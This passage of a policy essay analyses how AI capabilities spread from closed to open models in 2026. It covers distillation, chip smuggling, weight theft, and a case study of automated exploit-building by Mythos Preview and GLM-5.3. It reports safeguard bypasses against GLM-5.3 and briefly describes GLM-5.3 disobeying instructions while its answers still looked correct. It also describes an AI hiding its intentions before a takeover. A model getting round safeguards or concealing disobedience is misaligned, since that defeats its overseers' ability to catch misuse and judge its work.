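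Stopping distillation would be difficult. In the economic model of *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026), a large enough penalty deters it completely if the victim can reliably detect it. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes a grey market that makes detection hard. Resellers offer Chinese students, professors and programmers access to Claude at 70% to 90% below the official price, and some sell records of the conversations to AI developers. A developer can therefore get the data without opening an account. The US government could punish the developers directly, but in June, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, it shelved a plan to blacklist more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek.

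Better safeguards can at least protect particular abilities. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to distill hacking skills from Fable 5 but gave up because Anthropic's safeguards made the results worse. Its researchers then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. When one company improves its safeguards, distillers may therefore just switch to a competitor's model. Lambert also thinks developers could increasingly use open models as teachers, and nobody can cut off access to those.

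Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete end to distillation would set Chinese developers back temporarily and hurt independent laboratories most, because large technology companies have valuable data of their own.

### Smuggled and rented chips

American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, Anthropic notes in *2028*. DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips were worth about $1 billion, so at that price, $2.5 billion would buy 125,000 chips. The servers probably contained far fewer, since they include other parts and newer chips cost more, but that could still be enough to equip a laboratory the size of DeepSeek in early 2025.

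Prosecutors find only some of the shipments, so the total volume is uncertain. In the Institute for Progress's scenario with 4% of American output smuggled, those chips supply more than half of China's new compute, because China gets few others. If smuggling is close to that level, better enforcement could widen the compute gap substantially.

Chinese companies can also use chips without importing them. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to bring such remote access under the export controls, but the bill had not passed the Senate by May. The Commerce Department's November rule requires a licence for more than roughly 750 H100s per data centre. Running at full speed, that many chips would take two months to do the computation that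 went into R1, and today's best models required far more computation.

Rented data centres are easier to police than smugglers, because a data centre stays in one place and its owner has a business to lose. Lambert thinks restricting chips would do far more than trying to restrict distillation. Distillation also requires chips, since a company has to train on the answers it collects.

### Stolen weights

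A developer that stole a frontier model's weights would not need to train an equivalent. Distillation doesn't involve stealing weights, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the campaign's operators did not compromise a database.

It is unclear whether any government has stolen the weights of a closed frontier model, because the victim might not notice the theft or might not announce it. A developer with stolen weights could match the leader immediately, so the steady lag of published Chinese models suggests that they don't come from routine theft. But an intelligence agency could use a stolen model without publishing anything. Better security at American laboratories would reduce this risk. Chip controls would reduce it little, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

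### Who decides to publish

Small groups can't train a frontier model, so how soon they get a capability depends largely on which companies publish their weights. Companies often change their policies on this. Mark Zuckerberg called open source "the path forward" for Meta in 2024, but by April 2026 the company reportedly planned to keep its next model closed, at least at first. Baidu switched from closed models to open ones after DeepSeek published R1.

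Alibaba has published many of the most widely used open models, but Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* that it launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing the weights. Alibaba claimed, according to the report, that the model rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's. If that is right, Chinese developers may be closer to the frontier than their open models show. Without the weights, small groups have to wait for someone else to publish an equivalent.

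One company's decision to keep a model closed may not delay open models much. On 3 December, the American open model Ergo's lag was less than three months longer than Kimi K3.1 Pro's, so if Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro closed, the lag of open models would have grown by less than three months. A longer delay would require most of the leading open developers to stop releasing their models. People who run models at home depend more on whether companies such as Alibaba keep releasing small ones.

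A company can also publish a model after weakening a dangerous ability. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failures but left it far above its predecessor's 33%. Much of its remaining hacking ability probably comes from general skill at programming and reasoning, which filtering can't remove without making the model less useful. Since the weights are public, a skilled user could try to train the missing knowledge back in.

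### Whether controls could lengthen the lag

Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of the leader's compute and is six months behind. If distillation triples what the developer can get from its compute, which is one reading of Ho's guess, the remaining gap is about threefold. To close it in six months, the developer's methods and chips together must improve ninefold a year. If distillation adds nothing, they must improve a hundredfold a year.

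The table shows what would happen in each case if governments stopped distillation, and then if they also stopped chip smuggling and offshore rental. It assumes that losing those chips would cut the developer's compute to a thirtieth of the leader's, a drop similar to the one in the Institute for Progress's model.

| Explanation of the six-month lag | Yearly gain required | Lag without distillation | Lag without evaded chips either |
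|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation makes compute go three times as far | 9-fold | 13 months | 19 months |
| Distillation adds nothing | 100-fold | 6 months | 9 months |

A ninefold gain is easy to believe, because the fourfold improvement in methods that Amodei gives would be enough if the developer's compute also grew a little over twofold a year. A hundredfold gain would require methods to improve fortyfold even if compute grew 2.5-fold, which is near the top of Epoch's range, though within MIRI's. This comparison favours the view that copying matters.

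Other evidence casts doubt on how much distillation helps followers catch up. The number of exchanges Anthropic reported rose almost twelvefold between February and September 2026, but most measures do not show the general lag shrinking. This is only a weak objection, because better detection may explain part of the rise and American companies were also getting more compute. Amazon has plenty of legal chips, yet its best open model trails Moonshot's, which suggests that skill and priorities matter too. If the best-equipped Chinese developers have a third of a leading American company's compute rather than a tenth, they could be less than a year behind without any distillation.

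The evidence modestly favours the view that copying and evasion partly explain why the lag is short, and that stopping them would lengthen it. Stopping both completely might add three months to a year. Governments are more likely to reduce the supply of chips than to end distillation, so a lag of about a year is a more realistic goal than the two years at the top of Anthropic's range.

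## Automated hacking in 2026 as a test of the predictions

In 2026 a dangerous AI ability, building working exploits without human help, spread from a closed model to an open one while researchers were measuring it. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to attack it. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build exploits for sophisticated attacks on its own, and gave it only to selected partners. By the end of August anyone could download a Chinese model with much of the same ability. We can now compare events with the predictions several people made in April about what would happen if criminals got such a model.

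### From April to August

Within weeks, a second closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also completed one of the UK institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Open models took longer. On 23 July, UK AISI / CAISI reported that the open model Kimi K3 had failed to take full control of the target in any of 41 exploit tasks.

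Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three weeks later, on 14 August. The company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. The weights came out on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

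| Counting from | Counting to | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff start using a version of Mythos Preview, 24 February | GLM-5.3's weights, 25 August | 182 days |
| Mythos Preview announced, 7 April | GLM-5.3 announced, 14 August | 129 days |
| Mythos Preview announced, 7 April | GLM-5.3's weights, 25 August | 140 days |
| Fable 5 released to the public with safeguards, 9 June | GLM-5.3's weights, 25 August | 77 days |

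The 140-day figure is the most useful for policy because it is how long defenders had between learning of the ability and facing attackers who could download a model with it. It is within the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI had measured in July for hacking.

Few people looking at Kimi K3's results would have expected an open model to build complete exploits a month later. The change seems sudden partly because counting only complete successes can hide steady improvement on the individual steps. Suppose an exploit takes five independent steps. A model that gets each step right 40% of the time completes about 1% of its attempts (0.4⁵), or fewer than one of 41 tasks. At 80% per step, it completes about 33%, or about 13 of the 41.

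Z.ai also didn't need a new base model. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training and describes the hacking ability as "emergent". Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on hacking tasks, so only the speed of the improvement can have been a surprise, coming two months after GLM-5.2. Such a fast improvement is close to the sudden loss of the adaptation buffer that Toner had warned about.

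### How close GLM-5.3 came

On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits by itself. They did not find that the two models were equal, and Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, reported that GLM-5.3 fell just short of Mythos Preview.

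Other results put GLM-5.3 further behind closed models. Epoch's hacking index places it just below GPT-5.5, which scored well below Mythos Preview in CAISI's exploit test. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Irregular first saw this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 has only now reached GPT-5.2's level, open models are about eight months behind on long attacks.

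Z.ai's own figures also show GLM-5.3 doing better on some tests than others. It scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5. On ExploitGym, a test of building exploits, it solved 105 tasks to Kimi K3's 36, but scored far below the results Z.ai quoted for the best closed models. As noze points out, Z.ai adjusted the "two hours" allowed for each task so that every model could write about the same amount, so the limit was not two hours of real time.

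Scores for finding flaws may overstate the ability of any model that has seen the software before. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and found that GLM-5.3's memory of the code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs the company examined. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code.

GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits unaided, which was the capability that mattered in April, but it is probably weaker than Mythos Preview. If no open model matched Mythos Preview's full range of hacking skills before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, the lag for that full range was at least 211 days, or about seven months.

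### What a small group can now do

Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. None of these methods worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells Claude and benefits from the comparison, but Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the attack scenarios Irregular gave it. The exact rate matters little now that the weights are public, because people can modify the model in ways that Z.ai acknowledged it would be unable to control.

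Open weights also give attackers privacy. Saxe argued in June, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, that criminals had been wary of closed models because the developer keeps records of what users do. A group with eight data-centre chips could run GLM-5.2 unobserved.

The clearest demonstration of what GLM-5.3 can do against real software comes from Epoch AI. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman, Barry and four colleagues (2026) imitated an unsophisticated hacker with only public information. They targeted the period after Mozilla publishes the code of a security fix but before Firefox users receive the update. GLM-5.3 compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each. A user could have had files stolen just by visiting the attacker's page. Epoch gave the model up to 48 hours,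 and its fastest success took 12 hours.

The $1,000 excludes the cost of learning how to do it. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including early experiments and a realistic test environment. It spent around $100,000 more on Google's Chrome and failed. A criminal starting from nothing would therefore spend much more on the first attack than on the sixth, and would still have to get victims to visit the page. Epoch also helped defenders by reporting a previously unknown flaw that the attacks had relied on, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October.

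### What defenders did with the head start

About 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, initially got access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026). In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in the partners' software after about a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

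Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. Fixes came much more slowly there. The counts below come from Anthropic's public dashboard. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, recorded the dashboard in May, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) analysed it around the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, and Anthropic (2026) updated it in November.

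| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to the projects | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| About the end of August | 26,153 | About 2,550 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

When GLM-5.3 became available, open-source projects had fixed about one in six of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them and fewer than 2% of those its models had flagged. Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and the projects patched about 23. At that rate of patching, the existing backlog would take almost four years to clear. Users also have to install a patch before it protects them.

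These figures make the head start look worse than it was. Some reports are wrong or trivial, and projects may fix a flaw without announcing it. Garrity, who works for a security company, found only 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, compared with 421 on the dashboard. He also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as serious, while the maintainers agreed on only 51.3%. The table also omits the partners' own products, and companies with paid engineers fix their code faster. Anthropic reported that business customers had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a weaker, public model.

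In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has a sound reason for withholding details, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but without them outsiders can't check the 10,000 figure. Anthropic said in May that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying and fixing them. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

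### Whether harm followed access

Lambert collected several of the April predictions. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected "chaos". It is hard to say what would prove any of these three predictions wrong. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) was more specific, predicting in late April that attackers would increasingly exploit known but unpatched flaws over the following months. In June, Saxe predicted that attackers would probably begin automating their work on a large scale before the end of the year.

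Little seemed to happen for several weeks after GLM-5.3's release, until what people in the industry called "Black October". Silcock's *Is this the new cyber normal?* (2026) lists one week's serious flaws in software that thousands of large websites use. The most prominent was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP. PHP's developers had to schedule emergency fixes after somebody leaked the details, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026). Silcock also lists a set of Linux flaws that somebody had posted in the wrong group chat.

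Much of this was disclosure of flaws rather than attacks. When defenders use AI to look for flaws, they announce more of them even if no attacker has exploited any, so a surge of announcements is poor evidence of harm.

But intruders also used PHP2Shell to steal password data from a European government body, and showed signs of using AI agents (The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026)). Ransomware criminals used AI, with a person approving its actions, against an estimated 62 organisations (The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026)). Both cases fit what Chmura and Saxe had predicted. Neither by itself shows that the attackers needed an open model, because people also misuse closed ones.

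There is little evidence of attackers using open models in particular. Researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, but Axios reported this before GLM-5.3's weights were public. According to an AI-written summary in Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), Microsoft linked a Chinese-aligned group using an open agent framework to an October campaign against the Microsoft 365 accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. But a framework is the software around a model, and an open framework can work with a closed model.

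Other incidents point to other causes. The July attack on Hugging Face came from closed OpenAI models (Shen 2026, *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*). In October, a ransomware group reached more than 40 ports and shipping companies through their shared IT supplier (Cimpanu 2026, *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies*), a route that criminals used long before AI could help them. Le Fil IA reports that an Indian company that vouches for the identity of websites had used trivially weak keys, one of which was the number 4, so breaking them did not require Mythos.

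The lack of a clear link to GLM-5.3 is only mildly reassuring. A company that runs a closed model can spot misuse in its records and publish a report, but nobody keeps such records for a model running in a criminal's own data centre. Public reports will therefore tend to undercount open models. Criminals also need time to build tools around a new model, and they had less than ten weeks between the release of the weights and the end of October.

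### Lambert's claim about an open Mythos

Shortly before the October wave, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. He accepted that attacks would have increased, but expected an acceleration of existing trends rather than a new level of danger. His evidence was that little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3 crossed the same threshold.

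Some readers objected that nobody serious had predicted a true disaster, so Lambert looked for the April quotations. On 30 October he largely stood by his claim but said he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software, and he gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability. He had already taken the worry seriously in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, where he called the risk to computer systems far more tangible than earlier fears about open models.

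Developers of closed models were more alarmed. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but accepted that it could also help defenders. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with such skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

A quiet September after defenders had a head start doesn't show that April would have been quiet without one, which weakens Lambert's argument. GLM-5.3 was probably weaker than Mythos Preview and arrived 140 days later, when Mozilla and other large companies had already fixed many of their flaws. The lack of a catastrophe among open-source projects is also a problem for his critics, because those projects had fixed so few of the reported flaws by late August that the head start can't have protected them much. The most likely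 explanation is that the head start helped protect browsers and large cloud services, while attackers were slow to exploit the flaws that remained. If so, an open release of Mythos in April would have been considerably worse than GLM-5.3's release in August, but probably not a disaster.

### What the case means for each policy

Restricted release kept a dangerous ability from the general public for over four months, as its supporters say it can, and some defenders used the time well. It couldn't do more, because a Chinese company that needed no American licence decided when the delay ended. Z.ai's own 11-day delay was shorter than the two weeks that Anthropic says it takes, on average, to patch a serious flaw.

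The case offers little evidence that chip controls can keep a given ability from spreading. Z.ai reached that ability by further training a base model it already had, and noze notes that the release included instructions for running the model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Tighter controls might still have slowed the training, which takes a lot of computing power. The case also doesn't test whether controls can preserve a lead at the frontier.

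Supporters of open weights can point out that no catastrophe has happened and that the models are also used for defence. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in Linux, and it offers free scans to open-source projects. But the ability to attack current versions of Firefox for $1,000 is new and serious for small groups, and the argument that openness favours defenders holds only if they patch faster than they did in 2026. Ament and colleagues expressly made no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more.

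Preparation looks like the best policy, but it was the worst executed. In June, the agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a call to action. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took it to mean that they no longer thought automated hacking could be confined to responsible users. By then Anthropic could already find flaws faster than volunteers could fix them. More money for maintainers would probably have achieved more than another month of delay. Faster updates also help, but Firefox and Chrome now ship them weekly, and Epoch needed less than two days to build an attack. Even a patched program can remain exposed. *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how the Alpine Linux project upgraded its GitLab server, but a separate component kept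 the flaw.

A pause in April on training larger models might not have stopped GLM-5.3, because Z.ai needed only post-training. To stop it, the pause would have had to cover post-training too. A pause might have spared defenders from having to deal with the stronger closed models that followed, but this case is not evidence about the danger that most advocates of a pause care about.

### Why biology and loss of control are different

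Software is unusually easy to repair. Mozilla can write a fix in days and send it to 200 million Firefox users, whereas a vaccine can take years. But a biological attack is harder to carry out than a cyberattack. Slower repair makes biological attacks more dangerous by comparison, while their difficulty makes them less so, so a tolerable outcome in one field is weak evidence about the other.

Dangerous biology capabilities may also spread differently from hacking capabilities. The programmer antirez thinks developers can leave dangerous branches of biology out of an open model's training data and still have a useful model. Moonshot's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro showed that this is much harder for hacking. If antirez is right, open models could stay well behind closed ones in dangerous biology even while they keep up in hacking, provided every leading open developer leaves out the dangerous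 data.

Loss of control resembles automated hacking even less. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that society can wait and see how much criminals achieve with open models, because hacking causes damage through many separate incidents and governments can respond as losses mount. But an AI system trying to take over would hide its intentions until it was ready. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 disobeyed in a minor way by repeatedly reproducing memorised code after being told not to. Its answers were right, so a tester who checked only the answers would have given it full marks.

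## Published arguments that rely on incompatible assumptions

People often defend one policy with a belief about how fast AI capabilities spread and attack another policy with a different belief. Some of these beliefs contradict each other, but others only seem to because they concern different followers, years or policies.

### Earlier attempts to expose the premises

In December 2024, Sam Winter-Levy described the American debate over AI exports for the Carnegie Endowment, drawing on dozens of interviews. He sorted the positions into control, diffusion and leverage. Supporters of control want to keep advanced AI within a small group of allies, supporters of diffusion want American technology in as many countries as possible, and supporters of leverage want to trade access for concessions. Winter-Levy found that the first two groups often differ in their expectations about timing. People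 who expect sudden breakthroughs within a few years think even a brief delay for rivals is worth having, while those who expect AI to take decades to change economies and armies doubt that the delay justifies its drawbacks.

That explains how much each camp values a month of lead, but not how many months a policy can add. The two meanings of "diffusion" are also easy to confuse. Supporters of diffusion think AI will take decades to spread, yet they expect customers the US government refuses to supply to find a substitute soon. Both can be true, because adoption can take decades even if a rival soon builds a comparable model.

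After the H200 decision of December 2025, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argued that the objections to selling those chips depend on the same premise about timing, that superintelligence is close. It also argued that AI progress had reached a plateau. The first point is fair, but any plateau had ended by November 2026, when the length of task that models can handle was doubling every 3.6 months.

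In early 2025 Rhodium Group examined five "loaded assumptions" behind American policy, including what supports each one and what could undermine it. One assumption was that the United States could stop rivals from free-riding on its expensive models. Rhodium thought this doubtful, because "rapid technological diffusion is inherent to AI development". It also reported that the US export-control agency expected Chinese developers to fall behind as American data centres filled with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Rhodium expected those chips to dominate outside China by 2026. Most measurements in 2026 still put Chinese models three to eight months behind, so the gap had not clearly widened, though smuggled and rented chips make the prediction harder to test. Rhodium did not examine the assumptions made by the government's critics.

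Masoud's *Diffuse and Democratize* (2026), a paper for Georgetown's Denny Center, comes closest to deriving policy from the speed of copying. Masoud argues that if progress is fast and copying is easy, a large stock of chips gives "a temporary advantage at best", and countries compete on how well their institutions use AI. Whoever controls chips and data centres keeps an advantage if progress is slow and bottlenecks persist. Masoud expects a mixture of the two.

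The pace of progress and the ease of copying can vary separately. The outcome Anthropic hopes for in 2028 requires fast progress and slow copying, a combination Masoud leaves out. Kapoor and Narayanan expect slow economic change even though rivals can match the frontier within months. Masoud's main recommendation, that the US government should finance AI adoption abroad, applies in both of the paper's scenarios, so it doesn't depend on the speed of copying.

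### A test for apparent contradictions

Two claims about speed can contradict each other only if they concern the same thing, and four questions help to establish that:

- Do both claims concern the same destination, such as Chinese laboratories, open models or small groups?
- Do both concern the moving frontier, or both a fixed capability?
- Do they concern the same period?
- Do they assume the same policies, for example export controls with today's gaps?

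If every answer is yes, and one claim requires a longer lag than the other allows, at least one claim is false. If any answer is no, that difference may make the claims compatible, but usually only with an extra assumption that often nobody has defended.

An author who makes two conflicting claims has to give one up. If two allies make one claim each, neither has contradicted themselves, but a government that adopts both arguments will be relying on at least one that is wrong.

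### Years behind, or only months?

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that it might be possible to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. In November its chief executive, Amodei, rejected a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If the United States can stay up to two years ahead, it might be able to pause for one year and still build AI first.

Both claims concern Chinese laboratories and the moving frontier, but they apply under different policies. Anthropic expects the long lead by 2028 if governments stop smuggling, offshore rental and distillation. The fear of losing first place makes sense given today's lead of a few months. Anthropic also connects the two, since it thinks a close race makes governments reluctant to regulate.

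The timing is harder to reconcile because Amodei wants to slow down now without giving up "the United States' lead in AI", but the longer lead that could allow his extra year or two of safety research does not exist yet.

Graylin and Rosenwasser think the claim that America can't slow down because China won't "has collapsed", since China already regulates AI and Amodei now supports binding tests. They are right about tests, but Amodei still uses the claim to argue against a pause.

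Supporters of regulation can underestimate the delay it causes. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the usual safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. If that means 2% less compute, the delay is only about five days at fourfold yearly gains in efficiency. But a rule that makes a company wait 60 to 90 days can delay it by that long, however many chips it owns. The tenfold advantage also hasn't produced the 20-month lead that the same rate of efficiency gains implies. The essay is more convincing when it notes that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one, which would mostly remove the objection about China.

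The Trump administration has a related difficulty. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, call its AI policy "a paradox", because the White House is hawkish on trade but more willing than its predecessor to sell China leading chips. An official who thinks a lead of a few months is too valuable to give up for safety tests should also hesitate to sell chips that could shorten it. Sacks avoids this contradiction only because he believes restrictions mostly slow Americans down.

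### Mythos for everyone, and a two-year lead

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" and called on the United States and its allies to "maintain a decisive lead". On 2 June, it predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos "within 6 to 12 months" and might release them without safeguards. Less than three weeks earlier, it had published its hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months.

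The warnings concern a fixed capability that existed in April 2026, while the long lead concerns whatever the frontier is in 2028. The claims also assume different policies. They differ less than they seem to about where capabilities would spread. "Other companies" includes American ones, but the companies most likely to release such a model without effective safeguards are those that publish weights, and Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls Chinese laboratories "the global default for open-weight AI".

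Even so, the dates are compatible. Counted from April, the June prediction gave other companies about 8 to 14 months to catch up, which overlaps with the lower end of the lead Anthropic hoped for. The prediction was also cautious for hacking, because Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. If open models had stayed four to seven months behind that trend, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 delivered much of the same ability in less than five months. The evidence suggests this was partly because open models had sped up and partly because GLM-5.3 was still well short of Mythos Preview.

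Anthropic's two claims are therefore compatible, but a long lead over China would not keep abilities from criminals for equally long, because controls on China would not slow American open models. If Chinese laboratories fell 18 months behind while Amazon's open model Ergo stayed six months behind, criminals would wait only six months. To make them wait 18 months, governments would have to stop or slow American open releases too.

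Ergo's lag might grow if Chinese developers had less to publish, since open developers learn from each other. Nobody has measured by how much.

### Open models that rival the frontier and pose little risk

Defenders of open weights sometimes describe open models as nearly as good as the best closed ones, and sometimes as too far behind to worry about. Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote in July 2026 that the leading Chinese models were "at or near the frontier". In November, *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) described the models inside frontier companies as "far ahead" of open ones. danielms, who works for a company that serves open models, wants to stop frontier development and leave open weights alone.

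These claims conflict even though they were made at about the same time by people with similar policy views, who would all leave open weights legal. However, the claims use different measures. Graylin and Rosenwasser mean models that a business could use instead of an American one, while danielms compares open models with unreleased models that can speed up AI research. A model may be good enough for an insurance company but useless for automating a laboratory.

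Whether the gap is widening or narrowing also depends on how it is measured. Hedlin wrote in September that it was narrowing, while danielms thinks it is probably widening. Both could be right, because the gap in task length can grow even while the lag in months holds steady or shrinks.

These differences reconcile the descriptions, but they don't show that open models are safe. If a danger arises only at the frontier, such as AI that improves itself, open models' lag behind closed ones is reassuring for as long as it lasts. If a danger requires only a fixed level of capability, the lag is reassuring only until an open model reaches that level. GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by late August 2026, and the harm to a company hacked with one is the same even though closed models have since become better at building them.

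danielms's exemption for open weights would also expire. If the leading companies stopped, open developers could reach the stopped frontier within months, or somewhat later if unreleased models count. To keep the frontier where it was, governments would then have to stop the open developers too. danielms replies that smaller laboratories lack the compute for self-improvement. That might hold them back for longer, but Alibaba is not a small laboratory.

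A writer can argue without contradiction that a model is too weak to be dangerous because it lags behind the frontier, and that people could soon get the same ability elsewhere. The second argument requires only a short wait for the next equivalent model, and a model can be six months behind the best closed one while being two weeks ahead of the next open one. But once a model crosses a dangerous threshold, only the second argument still applies.

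Anthropic itself used the argument from substitutes against the June order on Fable 5. It is hard to accept that argument for a closed model and dismiss it for an open one. Anthropic can fairly reply that its argument covered one minor exploit, not everything Fable 5 could do.

### Chip controls that fail and backfire

Critics of chip controls often say both that the controls didn't hold China back and that they drove it to catch up. Graylin and Rosenwasser make both claims in one paragraph, writing that the controls "did not open a durable Chinese gap" and may have "accelerated the erosion" of America's position. Lewis writes in *H200* that Washington has hoped for decades, "without success", to keep China two generations behind, and that one result was more Chinese investment in chips. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* describes a robust black market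 and easy remote access, but also credits scarcity with making Chinese developers more efficient.

Each source appears to contradict itself, since its claims concern the same country, the same policy and roughly the same years. Scarcity can't inspire Chinese laboratories if they can get all the chips they want, and if they are short of chips, the controls are having some effect.

There are two ways to reconcile these claims. The controls may have caused a real shortage that hurt China less than its response helped. "No lasting gap" would then describe the net result, and "accelerated" one of the causes. Or Beijing may have invested because it feared a future shortage, even while chips were still getting past the controls. A critic who relies on the first explanation has to show that the response outweighed the shortage, and training methods that American laboratories can copy are not enough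 to show that.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that AI has outgrown an approach based on hardware. That would explain why the controls fail, but would make Chinese executives' complaints about chips harder to explain. According to the Washington think tank FDD (2025), Chinese founders have said that export controls, not money or engineers, are the main constraint on their progress.

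Graylin and Rosenwasser also give an example that weakens their case. After Washington approved limited H200 sales, they report, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying the chips in order to create demand for Chinese ones. A government that passes up better foreign chips when it can have them would probably build its own with or without export controls. They could answer that Beijing learned to do this from the earlier controls. If so, lifting the controls now would not undo that lesson, and China would be hard to keep dependent on American chips. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* disputes the premise, and argues that critics overstate how fast Chinese substitutes are progressing and how good they are.

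Supporters of the controls also switch between measures of success. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and, in the same paper, attributes China's short lag to gaps in them. The controls have been successful at limiting the number of chips in China, but much less successful at producing a long lead in capability. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to chips was the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. That could be true even if the controls have so far added only a few months to China's lag.

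Arguments for export controls can also exaggerate what would happen without them. Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* describes a scenario in which the controls end, "tens of millions" of leading Nvidia chips suddenly cross the border, and China races past the United States. Epoch expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026. China would have more compute without the controls, but it couldn't buy several times Nvidia's annual output at once.

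### Licences and unlicensed equivalents

On 10 June 2026, Amodei published an essay proposing that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of models with unacceptable risks (quoted in Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*). Eight days earlier, Anthropic had predicted that other developers would produce models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If that prediction was right, blocking the release of an American model would keep its abilities from criminals for a year at most.

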